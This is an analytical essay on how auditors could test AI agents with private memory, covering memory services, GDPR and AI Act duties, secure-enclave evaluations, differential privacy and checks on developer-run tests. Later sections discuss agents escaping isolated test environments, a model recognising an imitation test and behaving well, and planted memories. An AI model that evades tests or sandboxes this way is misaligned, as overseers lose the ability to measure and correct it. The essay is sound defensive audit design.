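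Zep's *Key Concepts* describes a graph for each user, with people and things as points and the facts about them as lines between the points. When a new message contradicts a fact, Zep keeps the old fact and records when it stopped being true. Zep says it then assembles a short text from the graph and adds it to the agent's prompt on every turn. The dates could help an investigator work out roughly which facts the agent had on the day of an incident.

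Letta runs the whole agent as well as its memory. Letta's *AgentFile (.af)* describes an export file that holds the agent's instructions, memory, message history, model settings and tools. Letta's testing software can create a fresh agent from this file for every test, which provides the resettable copy that a propensity test needs. But Letta removes passwords and other secrets from the export, so some tools won't work until somebody supplies new ones. The export also does not yet include archival memory, the long-term store that the agent searches. The file names the model but does not contain it.

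Companies can also store the memory themselves. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude issues a command to read or write a file, and the customer's application carries it out on storage the customer controls. Supermemory, a separate company, offers to store these files. If a customer accepts, Supermemory rather than Anthropic holds the memories Claude wrote.

### What the model's developer sees

The developer receives the text of each request, including any memories the application has added, but it can't see the rest of the store. How much of the store it could receive over time depends on how the application picks memories. If the application picked ten at random from a store of 2,000 for each request, 600 requests in a month would show the developer about 95% of the store (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰). But the application picks relevant memories, so the same few dozen will keep appearing, and a note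 about an old illness may never appear. The developer also has the memories it receives only for as long as it keeps its logs.

The software that searches an agent's notes can create another copy of them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, uses an OpenAI model by default to turn its notes into lists of numbers for searching. Someone who runs OpenClaw on another company's model, but has given it an OpenAI key for searching, may be sending OpenAI the text of their notes. OpenAI does not store this text permanently, but without ZDR it can stay in the misuse logs for 30 days. During that time, OpenAI could hold more of the notes than the company whose model runs the agent.

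### Agents that keep their memory on the user's computer

Most commercial assistants are each controlled by a single company, which runs the model, memory and tools. El Maghraoui of IBM contrasts these with OpenClaw, which she describes as a "loose, open-source layer" over whatever the user connects to it. OpenClaw keeps the user's preferences in one text file, long-term facts in another and daily notes in dated files. The user also chooses the model, according to *Agents Unleashed*.

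Copying this folder gives a tester nearly everything. It leaves out the working records of the background process that decides which daily notes to keep long term, because those are stored in a separate database. OpenClaw can also import memory from Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic, so notes that one company's agent wrote may influence another's.

Codex and Claude Code also keep local notes. Codex does so only if the user turns the feature on, according to OpenAI's *Memories*, and OpenAI did not offer the feature in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area at launch. Claude Code writes notes for each software project and loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of a session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Claude Code keeps these notes when it deletes old session records, so they may outlast the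 conversations they came from.

Testers who can read local files also avoid the gaps in what hosted assistants show their users. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), asking commercial agents about specific personal attributes recovered about 20% more stored memory than the agents' memory pages or general questions did.

Some people also run the model at home. Forlini notes that a small desktop computer can run some small open models but not the most advanced ones. Some owners fine-tune the model too. Developers cannot retire weights that people have already downloaded, so these instances are easy to rebuild if the owner cooperates. Instances whose owners do not cooperate are very hard to find.

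### How widely people use them

Public figures show that these tools are popular but not how many people's memories they hold. Mem0 reported in 2025 that developers had downloaded its Python package 14 million times. At the time, it had 41,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. By late October 2026 it had about 68,000, according to *Mem0 Explained*, by its competitor memU. OpenClaw peaked at 4.7 million downloads in a week, according to Summify's summary of a talk by OpenClaw's founder, Steinberger. Automatic installations can inflate download counts, so the number of users is probably much lower.

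Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By October, Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had more than 40 million, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), which summarises a report by the technology publication Every. Many of these users probably have no local memories, because the feature is off by default. Nobody can count the open-weight models that people have fine-tuned privately.

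### One invoice and three firms

Suppose a freelance translator runs an agent on her laptop. A hosted memory service stores its memories, GPT-6 Astra is the model, and an online accounting service sends her invoices. In January she told the agent always to ask before sending an invoice for more than €1,000. In October it sends a client an invoice for €4,000 without asking. This is what happened:

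1. She typed "finish the Lisbon job".
2. The agent's software searched the memory service for those words and received ten facts about Lisbon. The January rule was not among them.
3. The software sent her request and the ten facts to OpenAI, and the model asked to send the invoice.
4. The software passed this on to the accounting service, which sent the invoice.

Each firm could show that its own part worked as designed. OpenAI's log, if it still exists, contains a prompt without the rule. The accounting service has a record of a valid instruction from her account, and the memory service still has the rule. An investigator has to combine the three records to see that the agent had stored the rule but had never given it to the model.

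To find out how often this would happen again, a tester would need the October memory store, the same search software, the same model, the settings on her laptop and an imitation accounting service. The translator could supply much of this herself, since she can export her memories and pay to use the model, but she couldn't supply an old version of the memory service's search software. If she refused to help, the tester would have to approach three firms, possibly in three countries, and would still lack the files on her laptop.

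Businesses often use another firm's software to store what their apps remember about users. Mem0, which makes such software, describes one customer, Sunflower, whose app for people in recovery remembers each user's triggers and progress. The app has grown to 80,000 users with Mem0's software, and many of them may never have heard of Mem0.

The table shows who could help a tester in the main arrangements.

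| Arrangement | Who could hand over the state | Who could rebuild the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted memory service | The service, on its customer's instructions | The service, the customer and the model's developer together |
| Memory software that a business runs itself | The business | The business, while the developer still serves the model |
| Letta agent | Whoever controls the agent's account or server | Anyone with the export file, the model, new passwords and any archival memory |
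| Local agent with a hosted model | The user | The user, while the developer still serves the model |
| Local agent with an open-weight model | The user | The user alone |
| Privately fine-tuned open-weight model | Whoever has the adapter or the full weights | Anyone with the adapter and the original weights, or with the full weights |

### Which law reaches each holder?

A memory service that works for a business is normally a processor under the GDPR, so it can't give the stored data to a tester on its own initiative. The GDPR also requires the service to allow audits by the business or an auditor the business appoints. Those audits check how the service protects data, so a test of the agent's behaviour would need a separate agreement. If an individual signs up directly, the service is probably a controller. If users run the software on their own devices, the company that wrote it never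 handles the data, so it is neither a processor nor a controller.

The AI Act is less clear. It defines an AI system as software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content or recommendations. Mem0 uses a language model to decide what to remember, so it may well qualify, while a service that only stores files does not. If Mem0 qualifies, the company behind it is a provider, and the authorities can order access to check whether it meets the few duties that apply.

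Otherwise, the company is a component supplier, which the Act does not list among the "operators" who must answer such orders. If the agent is a high-risk system, the duty to agree on access in writing will cover the memory supplier too. The Act exempts most free, open-source components from this duty. Mem0's free library would probably be exempt, but its paid service would not.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act seems to fit memory services better than it fits ChatGPT, because at least one such service, Mem0, says it does not train models on customers' memories. The business that pays for the service would be the subscriber who could consent to disclosure. It might therefore be able to give a tester access without asking its users, unless its own privacy promises or a state law prevented it.

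A business that uses an agent is a "deployer" under the AI Act. If the system is high-risk, the business must assign people to oversee it, report serious incidents, cooperate with the authorities and keep any logs that are under its control for at least six months. The business could argue that a memory service's logs are not under its control. The Act imposes far fewer duties on businesses whose agents are not high-risk, so most of their duties concerning memory come from the GDPR.

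The translator is also a deployer because she uses her agent for work. The Act does not apply to private users, and American police generally need a warrant to search their laptops or phones.

### Should memory suppliers have their own duties?

A law could require large memory services to keep dated versions of each store, preserve a version when an authority asks, and export it in a standard format. American bank regulators can already examine banks' suppliers. Letta's export file and Zep's dated facts suggest that such a requirement is technically feasible.

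Some of the necessary tools don't exist yet. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes controls that would make memory auditable and recoverable, but it finds gaps in tracing where a memory came from and in confirming that a deletion worked. An investigator might therefore be unable to tell whether the owner, the agent or a stranger wrote a memory. *FORGETMENOT* warns that an attacker could plant a memory through pasted text that contains memory commands.

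Compliance could also be expensive for small firms. Mem0, which announced $24 million in funding in 2025, would struggle to pay for meeting rules written for Amazon. A size threshold would help, but it would exempt many of the firms that hold people's memories. Firms would also have to honor users' deletion requests in dated versions, and keeping those versions would give thieves more data to steal.

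Businesses could avoid the duty by running the software themselves. Zep already lets customers run its service in their own cloud or with their own keys, in which case an order to Zep might produce nothing readable. It therefore seems better to put the main duty on businesses that use agents for important work, since they choose the suppliers and can require exports by contract. Rob Gregory of the cybersecurity firm Optiv told Forlini that companies running open models themselves are "trading control for responsibility". A law could require such companies to keep a copy that a tester can run.

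### Keeping inspectors off personal computers

A similar duty would be much harder to justify for private individuals. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes a feature that builds Codex's memories from captures of the user's screen. OpenAI warns that the captures and memories may contain sensitive information and that other programs on the computer can read them. An official who could demand these files might see bank statements, medical results and messages from people who had never used Codex.

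Finding privately fine-tuned models would be even more intrusive, because the authorities would have to scan computers for them. The benefit would probably be small, since many local agents use hosted models, whose developers can still check requests for misuse, and most home computers can't run the strongest open models. Someone who had fine-tuned a capable model to cause harm would be unlikely to answer an inspector's written request, so it makes more sense to leave such cases to the police and the courts.

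### Testing popular combinations

Evaluators can learn a good deal from public components without seeing anyone's private state. Researchers already compare memory systems this way. *GASim* (2026), for example, compares its own memory design with Zep, Mem0 and others on LoCoMo, a shared test of how well systems retrieve facts. A safety test could use the same method to measure what agents do with the facts they retrieve.

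For example, a tester could write 250 lines of invented notes for Claude Code and put the rule "ask before deleting files" on line 10 in one copy and on line 230 in another. Since Claude Code loads at most 200 lines, it should miss the rule in the second copy unless it opens the file later. OpenClaw shortens its long-term memory file in the prompt when the file grows too large, and it advises users to enforce firm limits through its approval settings rather than through memory. A tester could also save the translator's rule in several memory services and measure how often a search about Lisbon returns it. These failures depend on the software and the size of the store, so the results would apply to many users.

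Cost is again a problem. Five models, four memory systems and three agents make 60 combinations. Running each of 20 invented histories 3,000 times on every combination would take 3.6 million runs, or $1.8 million at an assumed 50 cents per run. Testers could instead choose one combination as a baseline and change one component at a time, which leaves 10 combinations. With 300 runs per history on each, the cost falls to $30,000, and testers would still have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs. But they would miss faults that appear only when two components outside the baseline are combined, and they would have to repeat the work after major updates.

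The invented histories also have to resemble real ones, which testers could check with volunteers or long-running test accounts. Even then, testers would learn little about a model that someone had fine-tuned on unusual private data. Published results would still help small businesses, which could choose a combination that somebody had already tested.

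## Can a secure enclave test private state without revealing it?

A secure enclave might let outsiders test private state that its owner will not hand over and that invented histories cannot imitate. An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. A developer could load its weights, a bank its saved memories and an auditor its secret questions into one enclave, which would release only an agreed result. Engineers have built two-party versions, in which a developer hides its model and an evaluator hides its questions. Those versions tested base models, and adding a customer's private state makes the problem harder.

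### How an enclave hides data from the machine's owner

Encryption protects data on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data into memory to work on it, and whoever runs the machine can read it there. A cloud company's administrator could in principle copy a bank's prompts this way.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip also encrypts everything an enclave holds in memory, using a new key that it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

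Early enclaves protected a single program and had too little memory for a language model. Newer kinds, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

None of this helps if the software inside the enclave sends the data out. An ordinary server lets administrators log in remotely, and many programs send error reports to their makers. The people who build an enclave therefore remove remote login and restrict outgoing messages, and the bank will want proof that they did.

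### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation provides that proof using hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing a single character in a program gives it a completely different hash.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, the hardware and software record a hash of each layer they load, from the firmware up to the application. The chip then signs the list of hashes, and the bank compares the list with the one it expects.

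A hash identifies a program without showing what it does. Trask and colleagues want builders to publish the source code in a form that anyone can rebuild into an identical file. If even one honest person rebuilds it and gets a different hash, they can show that the program running is not the published one. The lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, are secret, so everyone has to trust Intel or AMD for those.

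An attacker could still defeat the check by replaying an old report, so the bank sends a random number that the new report has to include. An attacker could also pass on a genuine report with the wrong encryption key. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for running language models privately, prevents this by putting a hash of the enclave's public key inside the signed report. Only the enclave that produced the report can then decrypt what the bank sends.

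Large models run mainly on graphics chips, which have their own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to protect these chips with an enclave. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own enclave, which encrypts data, signs reports and switches off debugging tools. Alternatively, engineers can attach an ordinary graphics chip to the main processor's enclave, which then has to protect both.

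### A joint test by three parties

Case C needs this most, because the bank holds the memories and the developer holds the weights. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the bank's agent makes payments without approval. The following protocol extends the published two-party designs:

1. OpenAI, the bank and the auditor agree on the test software and record its expected hashes. They also agree on what will come out, such as whether the agent made an unapproved payment in none of 3,000 runs, in 1 to 3, in 4 to 30, or in more.
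2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. In the system that Trask and colleagues used, the host's only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party sends a random number, receives a signed report, and checks the signature, the hashes, the firmware version and the enclave's public key.
4. Each party sends its own material in encrypted form. OpenAI supplies the weights, the bank supplies the memory store and the agent's software, and the auditor supplies the tests and scoring rules. A party that is satisfied with the report then releases its decryption key, locked so that only this enclave can open it.
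5. Software in the enclave assembles the agent and connects it to an imitation payment system. It has no connection to the internet.
6. The software starts each run from a new copy of the same saved state and deletes that copy afterwards.
7. The scoring software reads the transcripts and releases the agreed result. The chip signs the result together with hashes of the weights, memories and tests. The enclave then shuts down, which destroys its memory key.

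This gives the auditor the resettable copy that a propensity test needs, and it leaves the bank's live accounts alone.

The parties may also want to hide some of their code from each other. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its program if those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This prevents leaks over the network, but a dishonest auditor could still smuggle information out in the result. For example, a hidden "test" could check whether a certain politician is a client of the bank and adjust the score to match. An exact score out of 3,000 could identify one client among 3,001, while the four bands can distinguish only four possibilities. The bank could also ask for somebody it trusts, perhaps its financial supervisor, to read the hidden tests first.

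Attestation also doesn't prove that the inputs are genuine. The bank could upload an edited memory store, and OpenAI could supply weights that it doesn't use for customers. One remedy is for the bank to give its supervisor a hash of the store every night. The uploaded store would then have to match a hash from before the test was announced. This would catch last-minute editing but not a bank that had kept a false store all along.

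For the weights, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) suggests running the everyday service in an enclave as well. Each customer could then check that the model answering a request has the same hash as the one the auditor tested. OpenAI would have to move its everyday service into enclaves to offer this.

### Publishing a count without exposing an owner

Calibrating a safety margin requires testing many instances, so the enclave would output a count. Suppose 1,000 people in Ireland let an enclave test their dots, and 12 dots, including that of the woman in Dublin, exceed the agreed threshold. If the auditor publishes the exact count, a journalist who knows that 11 of the other 999 exceeded the threshold can infer that hers did too. The journalist could also infer this if the woman withdrew and the auditor published a new count of 11.

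A standard defence, called differential privacy, is to add a random number to the count before it leaves the enclave. The enclave might publish 13.4 or 11.2 instead of a true count of 12. A common choice is Laplace noise, which is usually close to zero. With a scale of 1, the chance that the noise is more than t away from zero is e⁻ᵗ.

One person's result can change the true count by at most 1. With this noise, any published number is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely if that person's dot exceeds the threshold as if it doesn't. If the journalist thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that it exceeds the threshold, the published number can raise that to at most 73%. A starting estimate of 1% can rise to just under 3%. These limits hold even if the journalist knows everyone else's result.

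The noise reduces accuracy only slightly here. The published count will be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time, so the true rate of 1.2% will usually appear as between 0.9% and 1.5%. The auditor's estimate is already uncertain because the 1,000 dots are only a sample. For a count of 12, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of about 3.4, and the noise raises it to about 3.7.

Noise increases the required sample more when the auditor hopes to find nothing. In the calibration example, testers who found no large gains among 299 instances could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all instances had one. With noise, a true count of zero will often be published as 1 or 2. If the testers accept any published count up to 3, a sample with no large gains will pass about 97.5% of the time, but they need roughly 800 instances for the same confidence.

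Each further question about the same people also weakens the protection. If the auditor wanted 20 different counts from the 1,000 dots with the same overall guarantee, each count would need noise of scale 20. The results would often be wrong by more than 40, so they could not measure a count of 12. The host must also be unable to repeat the test secretly, because averaging many noisy answers reveals the true one. The threats Schnabl and colleagues consider include an attacker who returns a virtual machine to an earlier state. A public log of every run, kept outside the enclave, would make repeats visible.

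Noise of this kind protects individuals within a large group, so it does little for the bank, where the test covers a single agent. It also prevents the enclave from naming the 12. The software could privately tell each owner that their dot had exceeded the threshold, but the owners would decide whether to report it. An auditor looking for the few most dangerous instances would therefore learn that they exist but not where they are.

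### What engineers have built

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for private data analysis, ran an early trial in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It used an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud to test GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows from a public set of biology questions. Agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing time. Neither side risked a real secret, and both could see the model's design.

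Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a fuller protocol but had to run it on ordinary processors, because the Amazon Nitro enclaves they used had no graphics chips. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, to fit in the available memory. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed copy on a graphics chip. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 rather than $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times seems to compare the graphics chip with a processor that has no enclave.

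A propensity test of 3,000 runs, each producing 2,000 tokens, would take 38 days on the Cambridge prototype and a little over eight hours on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on graphics chips with enclaves could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

OpenPcc reports much more encouraging results. It compared Llama-3 8B running on one H100 with an Intel enclave against the same setup without protection. The typical (median) loss of speed was 3.78%, which would add about 20 minutes to that eight-hour test. The first token arrived 6.73% later at the median and 28.9% later in the worst case, a single very short prompt. Checking the hardware took about two seconds, but one check can serve a whole session. The prototype lacked a fully reproducible system image and the relay that would hide users' internet addresses.

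The first test with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. The model ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, used safety prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content in the country.

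Three compromises weakened the Gemini test. Google could not easily rewrite the model's software to use only public components, so AVERI agreed to run some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation reports, so Google supplied part of the proof as well as the model and the cloud. Trask and colleagues give the computing overhead as less than 5%, a figure they took from Nvidia and did not measure themselves.

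AVERI's staff also decrypted and judged the model's answers. This was fine for a base model, since the answers contained no one's private information. The bank could not allow it, because its agent's answers would quote the agent's memories.

| Project | Model and hardware | Cost of protection | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | A design, with no model | None measured | Links between graphics chips; fine-tuning |
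| 2024 pilot by Trask and colleagues | GPT-2 on an H100 | 71 seconds of computing in a 28-minute process | Real secrets; hiding the model's design |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Compressed Llama-3.1-8B on processors | About 110 times slower than a graphics chip | Graphics chips; larger models |
| *OpenPcc* | Llama-3 8B on one H100 | 3.78% less speed | Several chips; reproducible builds; side channels |
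| 2026 pilot by Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one H100 | Not measured | Full inspection of the code; independent attestation; several chips |

Medical researchers have come closer to testing with private state. Trask and colleagues cite MedPerf, a platform that tests AI models on hospitals' data without the data leaving the hospitals and has evaluated encrypted imaging models in an enclave. But unlike a set of scans, an agent's memory changes from one test to the next because the agent updates it as it runs.

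Some companies are also moving customers' everyday use into enclaves. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer Cohere plans to publish the software that runs its private service so that auditors can check it doesn't log or leak data. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a lasting memory that is protected in Google's cloud and available across a user's devices. If Google cannot read that memory, it cannot give a regulator a readable copy. A test inside the enclave might then be the only option unless the user hands over the memory, and Google would have to add the auditor's software to the code that users' devices accept.

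### Can someone break into an enclave?

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of secure enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on AMD's and Intel's technology. Some are side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing, while others interfere with the protected machine or its memory. In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment to extract keys that support Intel's attestation. An attacker with such a key could forge a report that an unprotected machine is secure and persuade the bank to send its memories there. Intel and AMD do not design these products to withstand that kind of physical attack.

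Parts of the system outside the enclave can also have weaknesses. The security firm NCC Group examined Google's Private AI Compute in 2025 and found a timing flaw in the relay that hides users' internet addresses, which could unmask users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure any one person's.

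The three parties can reduce these risks by renting the enclave in a data centre that none of them controls, so that nobody with a motive can touch the machine. They can also reject chips with old firmware, which OpenPcc's prototype does not do. A test that lasts eight hours gives an attacker much less time than a service that runs all year. Running the test on chips from two makers would make a forged result less likely, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also gives attackers two chances to steal the data.

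All of these measures still depend on the chip makers. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to read the data, which is reassuring when they are separate companies. But Apple's private AI service runs on Apple's own chips, so, as *OpenPcc* points out, the company that operates the service also vouches for the hardware. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, doubt that enclaves on company servers solve the privacy problem for messaging apps, whose end-to-end encryption gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy from the company that runs them.

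Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without ever decrypting it, would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but it is still far too slow. *OpenPcc* cites a recent system that produces about 0.2 tokens per second. At that speed, the 3,000 runs would take almost a year.

For the bank, an enclave with known weaknesses is safer than sending the memory store to an auditor's laptop, but less safe than refusing access. If a leak would endanger people's lives, the bank should probably refuse, and the auditor should work with invented records.

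### Models too large for one chip

Every enclave test described above that ran on a graphics chip used a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 such chips just to store the parameters, and running it takes more memory. Trask and colleagues write that the largest models are growing beyond trillions of parameters.

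The chips then have to exchange data constantly, and each link between them needs protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of the scope of their design. In 2024, a team at OpenMined warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model works, which gives OpenAI its own reason to hesitate. Nvidia now offers a combined report for several linked chips. According to *OpenPcc*, there is still no settled way to attest a group that includes chips from different makers, or to describe a model spread over several machines in one report.

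The first private instances in enclaves will therefore probably be small. In Case D, a user with a home-trained version of an 8-billion-parameter model could take part today without any developer's help. If the insurer's model in Case B consists of a base model and an adapter, it needs little more hardware than the base model alone, because the adapter is tiny. But if the base model needs 20 chips, so does the insurer's version. The behaviour of a dot running on GPT-6 Astra matters to far more people, but testing one in an enclave will have to wait.

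### Failures nobody can inspect

Suppose the joint test reports that the bank's agent made unapproved payments in 4 to 30 of the 3,000 runs. The auditor can't read the transcripts to find out why. The agent may have followed a misleading memory, or the imitation payment system may have failed to display a request for approval. A faulty scorer may have counted legitimate standing orders as violations. Enclaves make such errors harder to find because they switch off the tools programmers normally use to look inside a running program.

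OpenMined's software lets each party supply a fake model or data set with the same format as the real one, so that the others can debug their code outside the enclave. The auditor could also test the scorer beforehand on invented agents whose behaviour the auditor knows, then include a few of them in the real test and discard the result if the scorer misjudges them.

Afterwards, the enclave could encrypt the failed transcripts with the bank's key and send them only to the bank. The bank's staff could remove clients' details and show the auditor a few examples. If the bank refuses, the auditor can at least publish the score and the refusal. This is weaker than ordinary testing because an enclave can count only the failures its designers anticipated, while an evaluator who reads hundreds of transcripts often notices a problem that nobody thought to measure.

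A capable agent might also attack the test from inside. Enclaves block outside observers but do not by themselves contain the model, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its surroundings, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the test would halt. But they also say that the hashes describe each layer as it loads. A later change might go unnoticed unless the software keeps checking, so the enclave still needs a well-built sandbox and no network connection.

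### Who could still refuse?

Legal agreements and code reviews are now a bigger obstacle to small tests than computing costs. Trask and colleagues found that they took more effort, and a three-party test would also involve the bank's lawyers and security staff. Standard contracts and shared software that has already been inspected would reduce this work. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

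An enclave does not remove the legal questions either, because software inside it still processes personal data and the GDPR applies. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be a controller without having access to the data, so an auditor who sets the purpose of the test could be responsible for memories it never sees. The enclave should make it easier to argue that the test intrudes as little as possible, but the Dublin woman's former husband would still not have given his explicit consent.

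Confidentiality is only one reason to refuse. The bank may also fear a bad score, and OpenAI may not want an auditor to show that memory weakens its safeguards. An enclave removes their most respectable excuse, which helps in a negotiation or before a regulator, but no law clearly requires either of them to take part.

They could also agree to the test and then try to withhold the result. In OpenMined's system, the parties choose in advance who receives the output. If the bank receives it first and can decide whether to pass it on, the public will see only the good scores. The auditor should insist that the enclave send the result to everyone at once, and that a public log record the test before it starts so that people can tell if a result is missing.

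## Can an auditor trust tests that the developer runs?

Enclaves cannot yet hold a model the size of GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI already runs that model with its customers' memories attached. An auditor could write a test and ask OpenAI to run it on real dots inside its own systems. OpenAI would send back only scores, so nobody outside the company would read anyone's memories. This is simpler than using an enclave, but the auditor has to rely on evidence from the company under test.

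### How the arrangement works

Suppose the auditor wants to know how often dots pay invoices without approval. The auditor supplies invented tasks, an imitation payment system and a scoring program. OpenAI copies 200 dots, runs each copy 3,000 times from the same saved state, and reports the number of unapproved payments for each dot under a code number. It also runs the base model on the same tasks so the auditor can see the effect of adaptation. At an assumed 50 cents a run, the 600,000 runs on dots would cost $300,000.

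This works best in Case A, where the developer holds nearly everything, and in Case B if the insurer agrees. In Case C, the bank would have to run the test jointly with OpenAI, and the auditor would have to trust both. In Case D, the users could run the tests themselves, but little would stop them from editing the results.

Even an honest developer's tests need checking. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes how outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find coding errors, biased scoring, or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording. An auditor could not detect these problems from a list of scores alone.

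### What could go wrong, and how to check

| Problem | How it could happen | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy instances | OpenAI picks new dots with short histories | The auditor draws the sample from a list that OpenAI has already committed to | Dots that OpenAI left off the list |
| Substitution | OpenAI runs a more cautious model or leaves out the memories | Hashes of the weights and saved state; supervised re-runs | Hashes of files that OpenAI does not use in everyday service |
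| Weak elicitation | The test gives the agent a faulty tool or too little time | Planted instances whose behaviour the auditor already knows | Planted instances that OpenAI recognises |
| Selective reporting | OpenAI repeats the test and reports the best attempt | A signed log of every run | Rehearsals outside the logged system |
| Leaked questions | The test tasks end up in training data | Comparison of old questions with new ones | Training on similar tasks |
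| Test recognition | The model notices the imitation bank and behaves well | Realistic tasks; comparison with everyday use | Rare behaviour that everyday counts also miss |

Substitution is already a problem in developers' published safety tests. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) writes that no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one they are using, or that a transcript is complete. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, contrasts this with operating systems, where each component normally has a hash.

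To choose a fair sample, the auditor and OpenAI could follow these steps:

1. On an agreed night, OpenAI freezes a copy of every dot's state. It adds a random number to each copy, so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash, and then hashes it.
2. OpenAI combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. OpenAI publishes the last hash and the number of dots.
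3. The auditor then picks 200 positions at random.
4. For each position, OpenAI shows the dot's hash and the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the published one. With a million dots, that takes 20 neighbours.

The published hash is a commitment. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that someone who makes a commitment cannot change the data afterwards but can still reveal chosen parts of it. OpenAI therefore cannot replace an unfavourable dot after the auditor has picked it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar method for whole data centres, in which network devices record the evidence and inspectors examine a random sample of records to which the operator has already committed.

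OpenAI could still leave some dots off the list. If it left out 5% at random, an auditor with 50 ordinary accounts would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of their dots missing. These accounts would help much less if OpenAI left out only the riskiest dots, so owners should also be able to check that their own dots are on the list. An embedded assessor could confirm that the frozen files are the ones OpenAI uses in everyday service.

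The auditor can use some of the same accounts to check whether OpenAI's tests fail to bring out bad behavior. Months before the test, the auditor might tell five dots that their owner hates to be asked for confirmation, then measure how often they pay without asking. If the rate is 40% and OpenAI reports 1% for the same dots, either the test is faulty or the report is false. If OpenAI secretly altered half of all bad results and could not tell which dots belonged to the auditor, the chance that it would leave all five planted results unaltered is about 3%.

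A signed log prevents OpenAI from quietly repeating a test until it gets a good result. Suppose a dot makes an unapproved payment once in every 1,000 runs. A test of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of finding none, but the chance that at least one of five such tests finds none is about 23%. Each log entry can include a hash of the one before, so OpenAI cannot delete an entry without changing every later hash. If the auditor receives the latest hash every hour, it will detect a deletion.

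The auditor cannot keep the questions secret from OpenAI, which needs them to run the test. But the auditor can write new ones of similar difficulty for the next round. If a later model answers 80 of 100 old questions correctly but only 60 of 100 new ones, OpenAI may have trained on the old set. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 comparisons.

The hardest problem to rule out is that an agent recognizes it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. A real memory store should make the test more convincing than an invented one, but an agent might still notice that the imitation bank has no other customers. The auditor could compare the test result with the number of unapproved payments in everyday use. If dots behave much better in the test, the auditor should not rely on the score.

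### Re-running a tenth of the results

Suppose OpenAI falsifies the results for 20 of the 200 dots. An auditor picks 20 of the 200 at random and watches as OpenAI runs the test on them again. The chance of catching at least one false result is

1 − C(180, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.89

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that all 20 re-runs come from the 180 honest results. The re-runs cost $30,000, a tenth of what the original test cost.

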